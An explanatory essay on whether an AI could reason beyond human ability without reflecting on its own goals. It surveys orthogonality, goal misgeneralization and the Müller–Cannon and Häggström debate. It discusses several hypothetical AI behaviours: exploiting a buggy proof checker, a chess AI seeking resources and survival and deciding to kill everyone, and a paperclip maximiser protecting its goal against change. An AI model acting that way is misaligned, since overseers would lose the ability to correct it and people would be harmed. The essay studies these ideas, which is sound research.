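# Whether an AI could reason beyond human ability without being able to reflect on its own goals

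## What the question asks

Whether an AI could reason beyond human ability without being able to reflect on its own goals depends on whether intelligence is one ability or several that can exist separately. Mathematicians who prove hard theorems can usually also say what their goals are, and they sometimes question whether those goals are worth pursuing. The two abilities occur together in people so often that they are easy to mistake for one, but nothing guarantees that they will occur together in software. Philosophers debated this question before today's language models existed, and researchers can now test parts of it experimentally.

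Abstract reasoning means drawing conclusions from structure and rules in unfamiliar problems, as in mathematics, logic and novel puzzles. In mathematics and logic, other people can check the work step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, lists these among the fields where recent systems have made significant progress. It gives the example of two AI systems that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. Nobody has a comparable way to check reflection on goals, which may be one reason to expect the two abilities to develop at different speeds.

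### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable connection strengths ("weights"). It takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Later they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs receive scores and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human judgement or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned.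 A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube", while a model with one considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on coffee beans because the other two fit badly.

### Goals and training objectives

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it reach a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives deliberately odd examples of final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating decimals of pi forever. For a system calculating pi, getting a faster computer would be an instrumental goal, which it would drop as soon as it found a better method. Agents revise instrumental goals like this all the time. A final goal has no further goal above it to judge it by, so it is much less clear what revising one for good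 reasons would involve.

Rewarding a system for proofs doesn't necessarily give it the goal of producing proofs. The training objective is a scoring rule in the training code, outside the model. It shapes the weights, but the weights need not contain a copy of it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with a small experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021). An agent in a toy world got rewards for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was the right thing to do. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent still collected keys competently, although most of them could no longer open anything.

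The reward in that experiment was correct. The designers wanted the system to open boxes and rewarded it for opening them, but it learned to collect keys. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes such failures by distinguishing the objective the designers want, the objective they build in, and the objective that best describes what the finished system does.

An objective can describe a system's behaviour perfectly without being represented anywhere inside the system. For example, we can predict a thermostat's behaviour well by saying that it is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, without assuming that anything in the device represents that aim. Ngo and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes.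 The predictions and the favoured outcomes may be explicit components of the program or implicit in the weights.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a coding model with 32 billion weights. They counted a state as a goal if it forms before the action, can be carried out by different means, and lasts until the job is done. Their prompts listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found an encoding of the next task in 122 of the model's attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the text). Three tokens before the relevant code began, they could turn this encoding into a plain English description, which matched the code the model then wrote more than 90% of the time. (Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so the figure somewhat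 overstates how often the descriptions fully matched.) When they moved the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote C++ code for the same operation.

This is decent evidence that a language model can represent a goal, but the goals came from the user's prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model repeatedly rereads them from the prompt as it writes, rather than carrying them along. So the result concerns instrumental goals on a scale of a few lines of code, and it leaves open whether such a model has a final goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act.

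### Four abilities that go by the name of reflection

Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems "reflect" comes from using one word for several abilities. A single example can distinguish them. Suppose a user asks a system to prove the lemma that every tree with *n* vertices has *n* − 1 edges. A lemma is a small result used to prove a larger theorem, and a tree is a connected network of points (vertices) and lines (edges) with no loops. The natural proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for a single vertex and that, if it holds for all trees of one size, it also holds for trees with one more vertex.

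In its first draft the system takes the larger tree, removes a vertex at random and treats the remainder as a smaller tree. This is an error because removing a vertex from the middle breaks the tree into pieces; the vertex has to come from the end of a branch. The system notices this and repairs the step. This is **self-monitoring**, which means judging how well one's own reasoning is going. Psychologists use the broader term metacognition for both monitoring one's thinking and controlling it, for instance by switching strategies. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that papers on language models often use the term for plain checking and revising of outputs, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. This matters here because a chain of thought is text, and a system can look for mistakes in it the way a teacher marks a stranger's homework, without any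 view of its own inner workings and without considering what the proof is for.

Now suppose that before writing anything, the system predicts that it will get the induction wrong. This could be **introspection**, which means reporting one's own internal states from access to them. It could also be a guess from outside evidence. The system may have learned from its training text that language models tend to get inductions wrong, in which case anyone who had read the same text could have made the same prediction. There is dispute over how much more than a guess introspection requires.

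- Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition that doesn't insist on direct, privileged access and asks for the right sort of causal connection between the state and the report. The prediction would pass if whatever is about to spoil the induction also brings about the prediction.
- Song, Lederman and Hu (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, want more: the system's route to the information has to be more reliable than any route open to a third party at the same or lower computing cost. An observer with a cheap classifier and the text of the lemma must do worse.
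- Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that, for introspection in a strong sense, the system must represent its own state *as* a state of itself. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be very accurate, and they would not count it.

The definition in use here is close to the middle one, though the last point returns in a moment.

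Next the user asks the system what it is doing, and it answers that it is trying to produce a verified proof. If that is true, the system has **goal knowledge**, meaning that it correctly represents its own goals. But the answer could easily be false. Suppose training rewarded the system whenever an automatic checker accepted its proofs, and the checker had a bug. If the system exploits the bug whenever it can, its goal is to get the checker's acceptance, and a verified proof is only what its developers intended. The key collector would make the same mistake if it could talk and said that it was trying to open boxes, which was its training objective but not its goal.

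A system can therefore have a goal without knowing it, even when the goal is clearly represented inside the system. Singh and colleagues compare this to the difference between two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. The coding model's next task steers its output, which so far makes the task like a value in an ordinary program. The experimenters got the plain-English descriptions by copying the encoding into a separate run of the model and asking that run what operation was going on. This leaves open whether the model can obtain such descriptions by itself while it works.

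Last, the system evaluates whether a verified proof is worth pursuing. This is **goal evaluation**, which means judging whether one's goals are worth having, with the possibility of revising them. In the uncontroversial version, the system may drop the lemma when it finds that the larger theorem doesn't need it. Any competent planner has to be able to do this, because the lemma was only an instrumental goal. The disputed version concerns final goals, and here the system would evaluate whether proving things is worth doing at all.

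Goal reflection consists of goal knowledge and goal evaluation. The two are easy to confuse, because people who say their goals have changed have sometimes only found out what their goals were. According to Bostrom, we want our beliefs about our own values to change as we learn more about ourselves, but we occasionally change the values themselves, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to come to love it for its own sake.

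These definitions allow a system to be excellent at self-monitoring but very poor at goal reflection. The dispute is over whether something else prevents this.

### Being unable, and merely not doing it

Suppose an AI system proves a lemma without ever asking what proofs are good for. An observer learns very little from this about whether the system can reflect on its goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) list four ways an intelligent agent could fail to end up with better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise anything, or revise its goals but not act on the new ones.

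An AI that cannot reflect on its goals can look the same from outside as one that can but doesn't, since each carries on as before. But an unused ability should appear when someone asks the AI to reflect or when the task rewards reflection, while a missing one should not. Unchanged goals are especially weak evidence of inability. Bostrom points out that an agent's present final goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent still has them later, so an agent that thought hard about its final goals would usually have a reason to keep them. A system that examined its goal of proving theorems and kept it would still have made full use of its ability to reflect.

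The question is about an AI that lacks the ability to reflect on its own goals. A superhuman AI mathematician that could examine its goals but never did would not show that such reasoning can exist without that ability.

"Unable" is somewhat ambiguous for systems that developers can retrain. A model may fail at a task when simply asked, but succeed with a better prompt or only after more training on that task. Singh and colleagues exclude specially trained models from their introspection experiments because the extra training may teach a trick for one task without revealing anything about a general capacity. Anyone who claims that a model cannot reflect on its goals should report how hard people tried to get it to do so.

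### Superhuman at what?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Working out what is worth pursuing is surely one of those domains. People do it when they choose a career or draft a constitution. So a system that could not reason about goals would not be a superintelligence by this definition. But that conclusion follows only from the meaning of the word, so we learn nothing about minds from it.

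The word "virtually" might leave room for a system that reasons brilliantly about everyone else's goals but cannot reflect on its own. That idea is coherent, but the deficit is much stranger and more specific than the one people usually have in mind, and we would need to explain why such a general skill fails in a single case.

The question becomes meaningful again if "superhuman" is defined for a particular domain, as better than the best humans at a stated class of tasks, with nothing implied about other tasks. For narrow domains, the answer is then trivially yes. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero are far better than any human, and Müller and Cannon note that a chess program contains no knowledge of the world beyond the board. How broad the domain can be with the answer still yes is an open question. All of mathematics, for example, is broader than proving given lemmas because it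 includes deciding which problems deserve a decade of work, and it is not obvious that a system could do that without weighing goals.

There are three main views. The first is that skill at finding means is separate from reflection on ends, so a system could have any amount of the first without the second. This view draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The second view, represented by Müller and Cannon, is that general intelligence of the human kind includes the ability to reflect on goals. A system without that ability has only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to goals it has been given. The third view accepts that the two abilities can exist separately in principle but predicts that capable agents will acquire both, because an agent that understands its own goals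 is better at reaching them.

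## The view that reasoning and reflection on goals are separate

The case for separation starts with the philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He began with the abstract reasoning used in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. He uses arithmetic to work out how much to pay, but the arithmetic doesn't make him want to pay, and someone who had no intention of paying could do the same sum as correctly. According to Hume, reasoning about causes and effects has the same limit. We can use it to discover that one thing leads to another, but if we care about neither, the discovery won't move us to act.

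Hume also thought that reasoning cannot correct a desire directly. A belief can be false because it represents something, but a desire (Hume's word is "passion") represents nothing, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall represents nothing. Reasoning can therefore reveal a mistake only in a belief the desire rests on or in the means chosen to satisfy it. Someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched may have made neither mistake, and then, for Hume, his preference is not contrary to reason.

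If Hume is right, even a very good mathematician couldn't evaluate a final goal by reasoning alone. Hume thought reason often seems to judge our ends because some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. On this account, when a woman "reasons herself out of" taking revenge, a calm desire has outweighed a violent one. A system with a single desire would have nothing to weigh against it, however well it reasoned.

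Knowing one's goals is different from evaluating them. Whether someone wants revenge is a fact about that person, and Hume thought the purpose of reasoning was to discover facts. He also remarked that we know our calm desires more by their effects than by feeling them, which suggests that people sometimes have to infer their own goals from their behavior. So his argument separates reasoning from evaluating goals, but it gives no reason to expect a superb reasoner to be ignorant of its own goals.

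### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals as its axes, where each point is a logically possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which this discussion calls instrumental intelligence. This kind of planning can serve any goal.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with hypothetical aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip we make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could solve the same problem with the same thinking, so its odd goal needn't make it any less intelligent.

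Hume's theory supports the thesis by answering the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire moral beliefs that changed what it wanted. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

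Bostrom comes closest to the question of reflection when he discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still plan flawlessly and so be very intelligent. He adds that the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if there were moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, as long as an agent could plan flawlessly while "lacking some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper".

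An inability to evaluate one's own goals could be a lack of this sort. But Bostrom only says that if such an agent is possible, moral facts are no threat to his thesis. He doesn't argue that such an agent is possible or say what faculty it would lack.

Bostrom's argument also depends a good deal on his definition of intelligence. If intelligence just means skill at finding means to ends, then questioning one's ends isn't part of it, but that follows only from how he uses the word.

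### Armstrong's narrower version

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted form of the thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will never get anything done. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. He argues in three steps that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any other final goal.

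The first step concerns theoretical agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal it receives, so it could be given any measurable goal. To extend the argument to agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines a being that has unlimited resources and some goal G, and that tries to design a smaller agent with the same goal for our world. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must say that this being would fail, that evolution could never produce such an agent, and that a motivated human society couldn't create one even with a million years to try.

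Armstrong next considers AI systems at the human level. If any person has ever had a certain goal, we could presumably build an AI with that goal, if necessary by copying the person's brain in software. People's final goals are varied, but the things they do as a means to something else are more varied still, especially under threat. Armstrong suggests building such a threat into the AI. One part would be a capable agent that values its own survival above everything else. The other would be a monitor, needing hardly any intelligence, that punishes or erases the agent whenever progress towards G is too slow. The combined system would pursue G.

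Armstrong's last step concerns superhuman AIs, which some people expect to converge on a small set of goals, perhaps moral ones. He replies that designers who wanted goal G would do everything they could to stop their AI from drifting away from it. He also describes an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle about the consequences of each available action and choose the best one for G. Together, the two would act as a superintelligent agent with goal G.

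In this last construction, the pair plans at a superhuman level, but its ability to reflect on G could be only human-level, since G belongs to the human-level part. So planning and reflection needn't improve together, an implication Armstrong doesn't discuss. The pair can still reflect, though. Armstrong requires a human-level AI to be able to debate the role of religion in politics as well as an average person, and a system that can do that can presumably discuss its own goals too.

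His definition of a goal is also undemanding. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Even a thermostat would have a goal by this definition. The definition therefore allows for an intelligent agent that doesn't know its own goals, but it doesn't show that such an agent could exist.

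### From any goal to no reflection

The orthogonality thesis is about the relationship between intelligence and the content of an agent's goals, not the ability to reflect on them. Even if intelligence and goals vary independently, a highly intelligent agent might still need to be able to reflect on its goals. The thesis would still be true if every agent on Bostrom's graph had perfect knowledge of its goals.

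Some defenders of orthogonality insist that their agents can reflect on their goals. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which some possible agent pursues paperclips, from a strong form, on which this agent needn't be inefficient or have "any weird defects of reflectivity". If an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because a built-in blindness stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, that blindness would probably limit its intelligence in other ways. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would then outperform it, and the strong form would be false. Defenders of the strong form have in mind an agent that examines its goal and keeps it, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the murders.

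Going from orthogonality to an AI that cannot reflect on its goals therefore requires a separate argument, and the Arbital article also contains the best material for one. To make paperclips well, an agent has to answer questions such as "How many paperclips will this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce more?". These questions are factual, and none is about whether paperclips are worth making. The agent must also decide which experiments to run and which questions to think about first, but it can rank those by their expected effect on the number of paperclips. It could apparently do all of this without evaluating its goal.

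This is a good argument about goal evaluation, but it is weaker for goal knowledge, because some of the factual questions may concern the agent itself. If the agent plans to build a successor, it has to work out what kind of successor would keep making paperclips. If it expects somebody to modify it, it has to predict what it would do afterwards. An agent probably could not answer these questions reliably without some representation of its current goals. A system that only proves the lemmas people give it never has to answer them, so the argument is most convincing for superhuman ability in a limited domain and gets weaker as the agent's tasks begin to include its own future.

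### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt's essay on free will, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), contains the closest philosophical description of a strong reasoner that doesn't reflect on its goals. It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some other desire. A second-order volition is a type of second-order desire in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

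One of his examples shows why the last distinction matters. A therapist who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand her patients better. She wants to want the drug, which is a second-order desire. But she doesn't want the craving to make her take it, so her desire isn't a second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and she wants to act on the second desire. When the craving is too strong and she takes the drug, she acts against her second-order volition. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a being with desires but no second-order volitions. He may feel the same conflict, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. According to lecture notes from MIT, Frankfurt thought animals and young children are wantons too.

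Frankfurt says explicitly that a wanton may be able to reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he does not care whether his desires are desirable. We can easily imagine a wanton mathematician who proves theorems better than anyone alive because she wants to, but who has never cared that this is what she wants.

Frankfurt and Hume together give a stronger case for separation than either does alone. A second-order volition is itself a desire, and if Hume is right, reasoning alone never produces a desire. The wanton mathematician could then keep improving at mathematics without ever starting to care which of her desires moves her. Examining her desires would require reasoning, but she can reason perfectly well without wanting to examine them. The weak point is Hume's premise, which many philosophers reject, and anyone who rejects it has more reason to accept Müller and Cannon's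 opposing view.

Even if the premise is granted, the wanton is not an example of an AI that *cannot* reflect on its goals, partly because a being can know about desires that it doesn't care about. The wanton addict could accurately tell a doctor that he wants the drug. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare says that wantons have second-order desires, which require representing first-order ones. The other MIT notes describe the wanton addict as having no desires about his desire at all. Frankfurt's definition permits both kinds of wanton, since it excludes only second-order volitions. The wanton may therefore have full knowledge of its goals.

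The wanton may also be able to evaluate his goals. A clever one could probably list the ways the drug is ruining his life and explain why another person in his position would want to quit. If only indifference stops him from evaluating his own goals, he resembles Müller and Cannon's agent that can reflect but doesn't. Frankfurt coherently describes someone who reasons excellently without any concern for his goals. An AI that was unable to reflect on its goals would have to lack more than this concern, and it might lack something that excellent reasoning also needs.

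### Possible and likely

These arguments are all about what could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we liked. Armstrong says his results cannot be considered to "prove" the thesis for agents that people might really build, though they make it more likely. An earlier online draft of *General purpose intelligence* claimed that if we can build human-level AI at all, we can build it with any goal. The journal version changed this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals".

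The large number of possible minds doesn't show that an AI is likely to reason beyond human ability without being able to reflect on its goals. There are 2^1,000,000 minds that can be described in a million bits, and one could argue that at least one of them must be a superhuman reasoner that can't reflect on its goals. But the same argument would give us a superhuman reasoner that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital raises this objection and acknowledges that the size of the space supports only a very weak version of orthogonality, because the minds in question might be feeble, hard to specify or unlikely ever to occur. The same limits apply when the argument is about reflection.

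In a comment on the same article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with enormous computing power, or whether it also had to be efficient. With unlimited computing power, a program could prove every provable theorem by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof of the theorem it was given. No human mathematician can do this, and the program would contain no representation of its own goals. So superhuman reasoning without reflection on goals is certainly possible if computing power is unlimited. But the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so no physical computer could check enough of them to find an interesting proof. Game-playing and theorem-proving programs that run on real hardware are much better evidence that reasoning and reflection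 on goals are separate, at least in their own domains.

Bostrom argues that agents acting in the world at large usually have a reason to keep their final goals. This suggests that reasoning and reflection on goals would not be completely separate in such agents, because an agent can hardly protect its goals deliberately without representing what they are. His typical superintelligence would therefore know what its goals are, even if it never asked whether they were worth having.

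## The view that general intelligence includes reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon doubt that an AI could be intelligent enough to escape human control and still be unable to ask whether its goals are worth having. They reached this view by looking for a flaw in a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. One premise, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and humans would not be able to control it. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. If both are true, a superintelligent AI might have a goal that leads to our extinction, and we would be unable to stop it.

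Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In that case the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

People who make the singularity claim have in mind something like human intelligence, only more of it. Müller and Cannon call this human kind of intelligence general intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the claim in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed us at every intellectual activity could design better machines than we can, because designing machines is one such activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

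The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, concerns instrumental intelligence, which they connect with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In decision theory an agent assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *a*, this is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose the utility is the number of paperclips the agent makes. A plan with an even chance of making 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50, so the agent prefers a plan that is sure to make 60. The agent can become more intelligent by estimating probabilities better or thinking of better plans, but U stays the same. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Vassend, who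 points out that nothing in the mathematics prevents an agent from revising U and leaving P alone. Decision theorists have mostly neglected the possibility.

Repairing the argument requires using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence, but then the orthogonality thesis seems false to them. People reflect on their goals, especially when two conflict and they have to decide which matters more. Somebody who grew up counting grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an intellect far beyond ours couldn't do the same.

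Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is more than Bostrom claimed. This objection doesn't refute their own claim that general intelligence includes that ability, but so far the only support for it is that humans, the one example of general intelligence we know well, can reflect on their goals.

### The argument from frames

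Müller and Cannon make their more original argument when they interpret intelligence as instrumental in both premises. They grant that a superintelligence of this kind is possible but doubt that it would threaten humanity. Game-playing programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence on the board but pose no such threat. Müller and Cannon explain this with the notion of a frame, roughly the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. A chess program's frame is the chessboard.

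The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. Its goal is to play as well as possible, and it realizes that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might then study its opponents' psychology and conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. It can reach these conclusions only by looking beyond chess moves to the wider world. Müller and Cannon consider this ability an important feature of general intelligence. They cite Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that intelligence can always "jump out of the task" it is performing and survey what it has done.

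They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem, to fight and stay alive, remains much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the battlefield changes, she decides which of her goals matter now, and she may realise that she should lose a battle to win the war.

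An AI that threatened humanity would have to widen its frame as the general does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine told to fetch coffee would realise that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a machine could realise that its survival is relevant but could never realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant too.

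They illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the view they criticise, AlphaGo+++ could think that it might win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly couldn't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination might make others suffer, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

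In this second group, only the thoughts about what is honourable or important clearly require an agent to evaluate its goals. Whether world domination would make people suffer is a factual question, and a program that planned to dominate the world would need to answer it to predict resistance. Müller and Cannon also list the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which an agent could accept for purely practical reasons, because inconsistent goals would make it work against itself.

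They allow AlphaGo+++ to think that dominating the world would improve its chances of achieving its goals. To think this, the program must already represent itself as having goals. The frames argument therefore gives fairly strong support to the claim that an agent must know its own goals, at least if it plans in the wider world.

The argument gives less support to the claim that general intelligence includes evaluating goals. In Müller and Cannon's examples, people who widen the frame arrive at something they already care about. A general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and an adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win because the adult wants them both to enjoy the game. What counts as relevant depends on the goal, so an agent whose only final goal was to win at Go could keep widening its frame and finding more things that affected its chances of winning,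 but it might never find anything to weigh against winning. This suggests a principled distinction between asking what would serve a goal and asking whether the goal is worth serving.

Müller and Cannon could reply that some generals also ask whether the war is just. But a general may ask this because she already cares about justice, as Hume would expect. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors, posting as VCM, considered whether an agent must keep some goal fixed to judge anything at all, and said they had no theory of normative judgement to settle this. They need one to explain how an agent with a single final goal could come to judge that goal.

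Hofstadter's remark is also true of reasoners that never evaluate their goals. A theorem prover that has failed for hours to prove a statement might start checking whether the statement is provable at all. It would then be jumping out of its task in a way that matters a great deal in mathematics, without evaluating whether proofs are worth having.

Müller and Cannon suggest that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through some widening of frames, to unlimited consideration of goals. They allow that designers might find a technical way to build a system between these extremes. So anyone who thinks an AI's reflection would stop short of its own goals needs to explain why, but the frames argument doesn't show that no explanation exists.

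### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Some of the disagreement is about which abilities to call intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing is a form of intelligence. Agents with that ability could disagree with the goals that people assigned to them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead defines intelligence as optimising for a given goal, and treats questioning the goal as part of wisdom. On that account, wisdom and intelligence may use the same computing machinery and still be separate properties.

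Neither choice of words can tell us whether a system could have one ability without the other.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason that doesn't depend on definitions. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so the paper treats the complete separation of intelligence and values as highly unrealistic. This may be right about organisms, but it connects intelligence with *having* values, not with examining them. A bird's need for food shapes how it learns where to find it, but the bird needn't consider whether that need is a good one. An AI also needn't have the same history as an organism.

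### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He discusses the four ways Müller and Cannon say an intelligent agent might fail to end up with better goals.

Häggström quickly dismisses two of the possibilities. A superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would contradict Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. An AI that revised its goals but didn't act on the new ones would contradict the meaning of "goal", because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If a machine announces that it now wants to preserve ecosystems but keeps turning them into paperclips, Häggström would say its goal is still paperclips.

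Häggström is less certain about an AI that could reflect on its final goals but didn't. A superintelligence would constantly think about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. People seem to benefit from occasionally stepping back to consider their lives as a whole, and they do so more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it even more. He admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the answer may depend on how the designers build the system.

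Häggström's main argument concerns an AI that reflects on its final goal but never revises it. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion to compare the two goals, and until it decides, its only criterion is the number of paperclips. So it compares how many paperclips it expects if it keeps its goal with how many it expects if it switches. An agent that cares about ecosystems will usually make fewer paperclips, so the maximiser keeps its goal. Häggström calls an agent's instrumental goal of protecting its final goal *goal integrity*.

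The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like "maximise paperclips until you come across a worthier goal, then pursue that".

Häggström describes one way to make a real paperclip maximiser change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its final goal, but it still uses the old goal to choose the new one. Häggström notes that the example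 seems to fail under functional decision theory, a controversial theory partly motivated by the wish to make agents resistant to blackmail.

An agent that reasons like this can reflect on its goals. It knows what its goal is, can imagine having another, and can predict what it would do in each case. Häggström thinks such an AI would understand its goals better than we understand ours. He suggests that people search for the meaning of life partly because they don't clearly understand their final goals, if they have any. On his view, the flexibility about goals that Müller and Cannon treat as a sign of general intelligence may come from confusion.

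But he assumes that the AI has this clear insight and doesn't explain how the AI would get it. The key-collecting agent had a goal that differed from its training objective, and a more intelligent system trained the same way could easily be wrong about which of the two it was pursuing. If it mistakenly believed its goal was to open boxes, goal integrity might lead it to protect that goal and let somebody remove its real one.

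### Two ways for a thought to be accessible

Häggström also thinks Müller and Cannon's lists of thoughts depend on an ambiguity. A thought is *weakly accessible* to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Since a superintelligence has all our cognitive abilities, any thought we can consider is weakly accessible to it. But the thought may not be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence also helps an agent avoid false conclusions. For example, a more intelligent agent should find it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

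AlphaGo+++ supposedly couldn't think, for example, that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins, this claim is false, because that number is one of the things that stay equal. According to Häggström, the program rejects the claim because it is intelligent enough to see this.

Müller and Cannon, however, meant utility in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's sense, as pleasure and the absence of pain, as Müller explained in the online discussion. Häggström's paper covers this reading too. The program could work out that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, but it would have no reason to avoid it, since its only goal is to win at Go.

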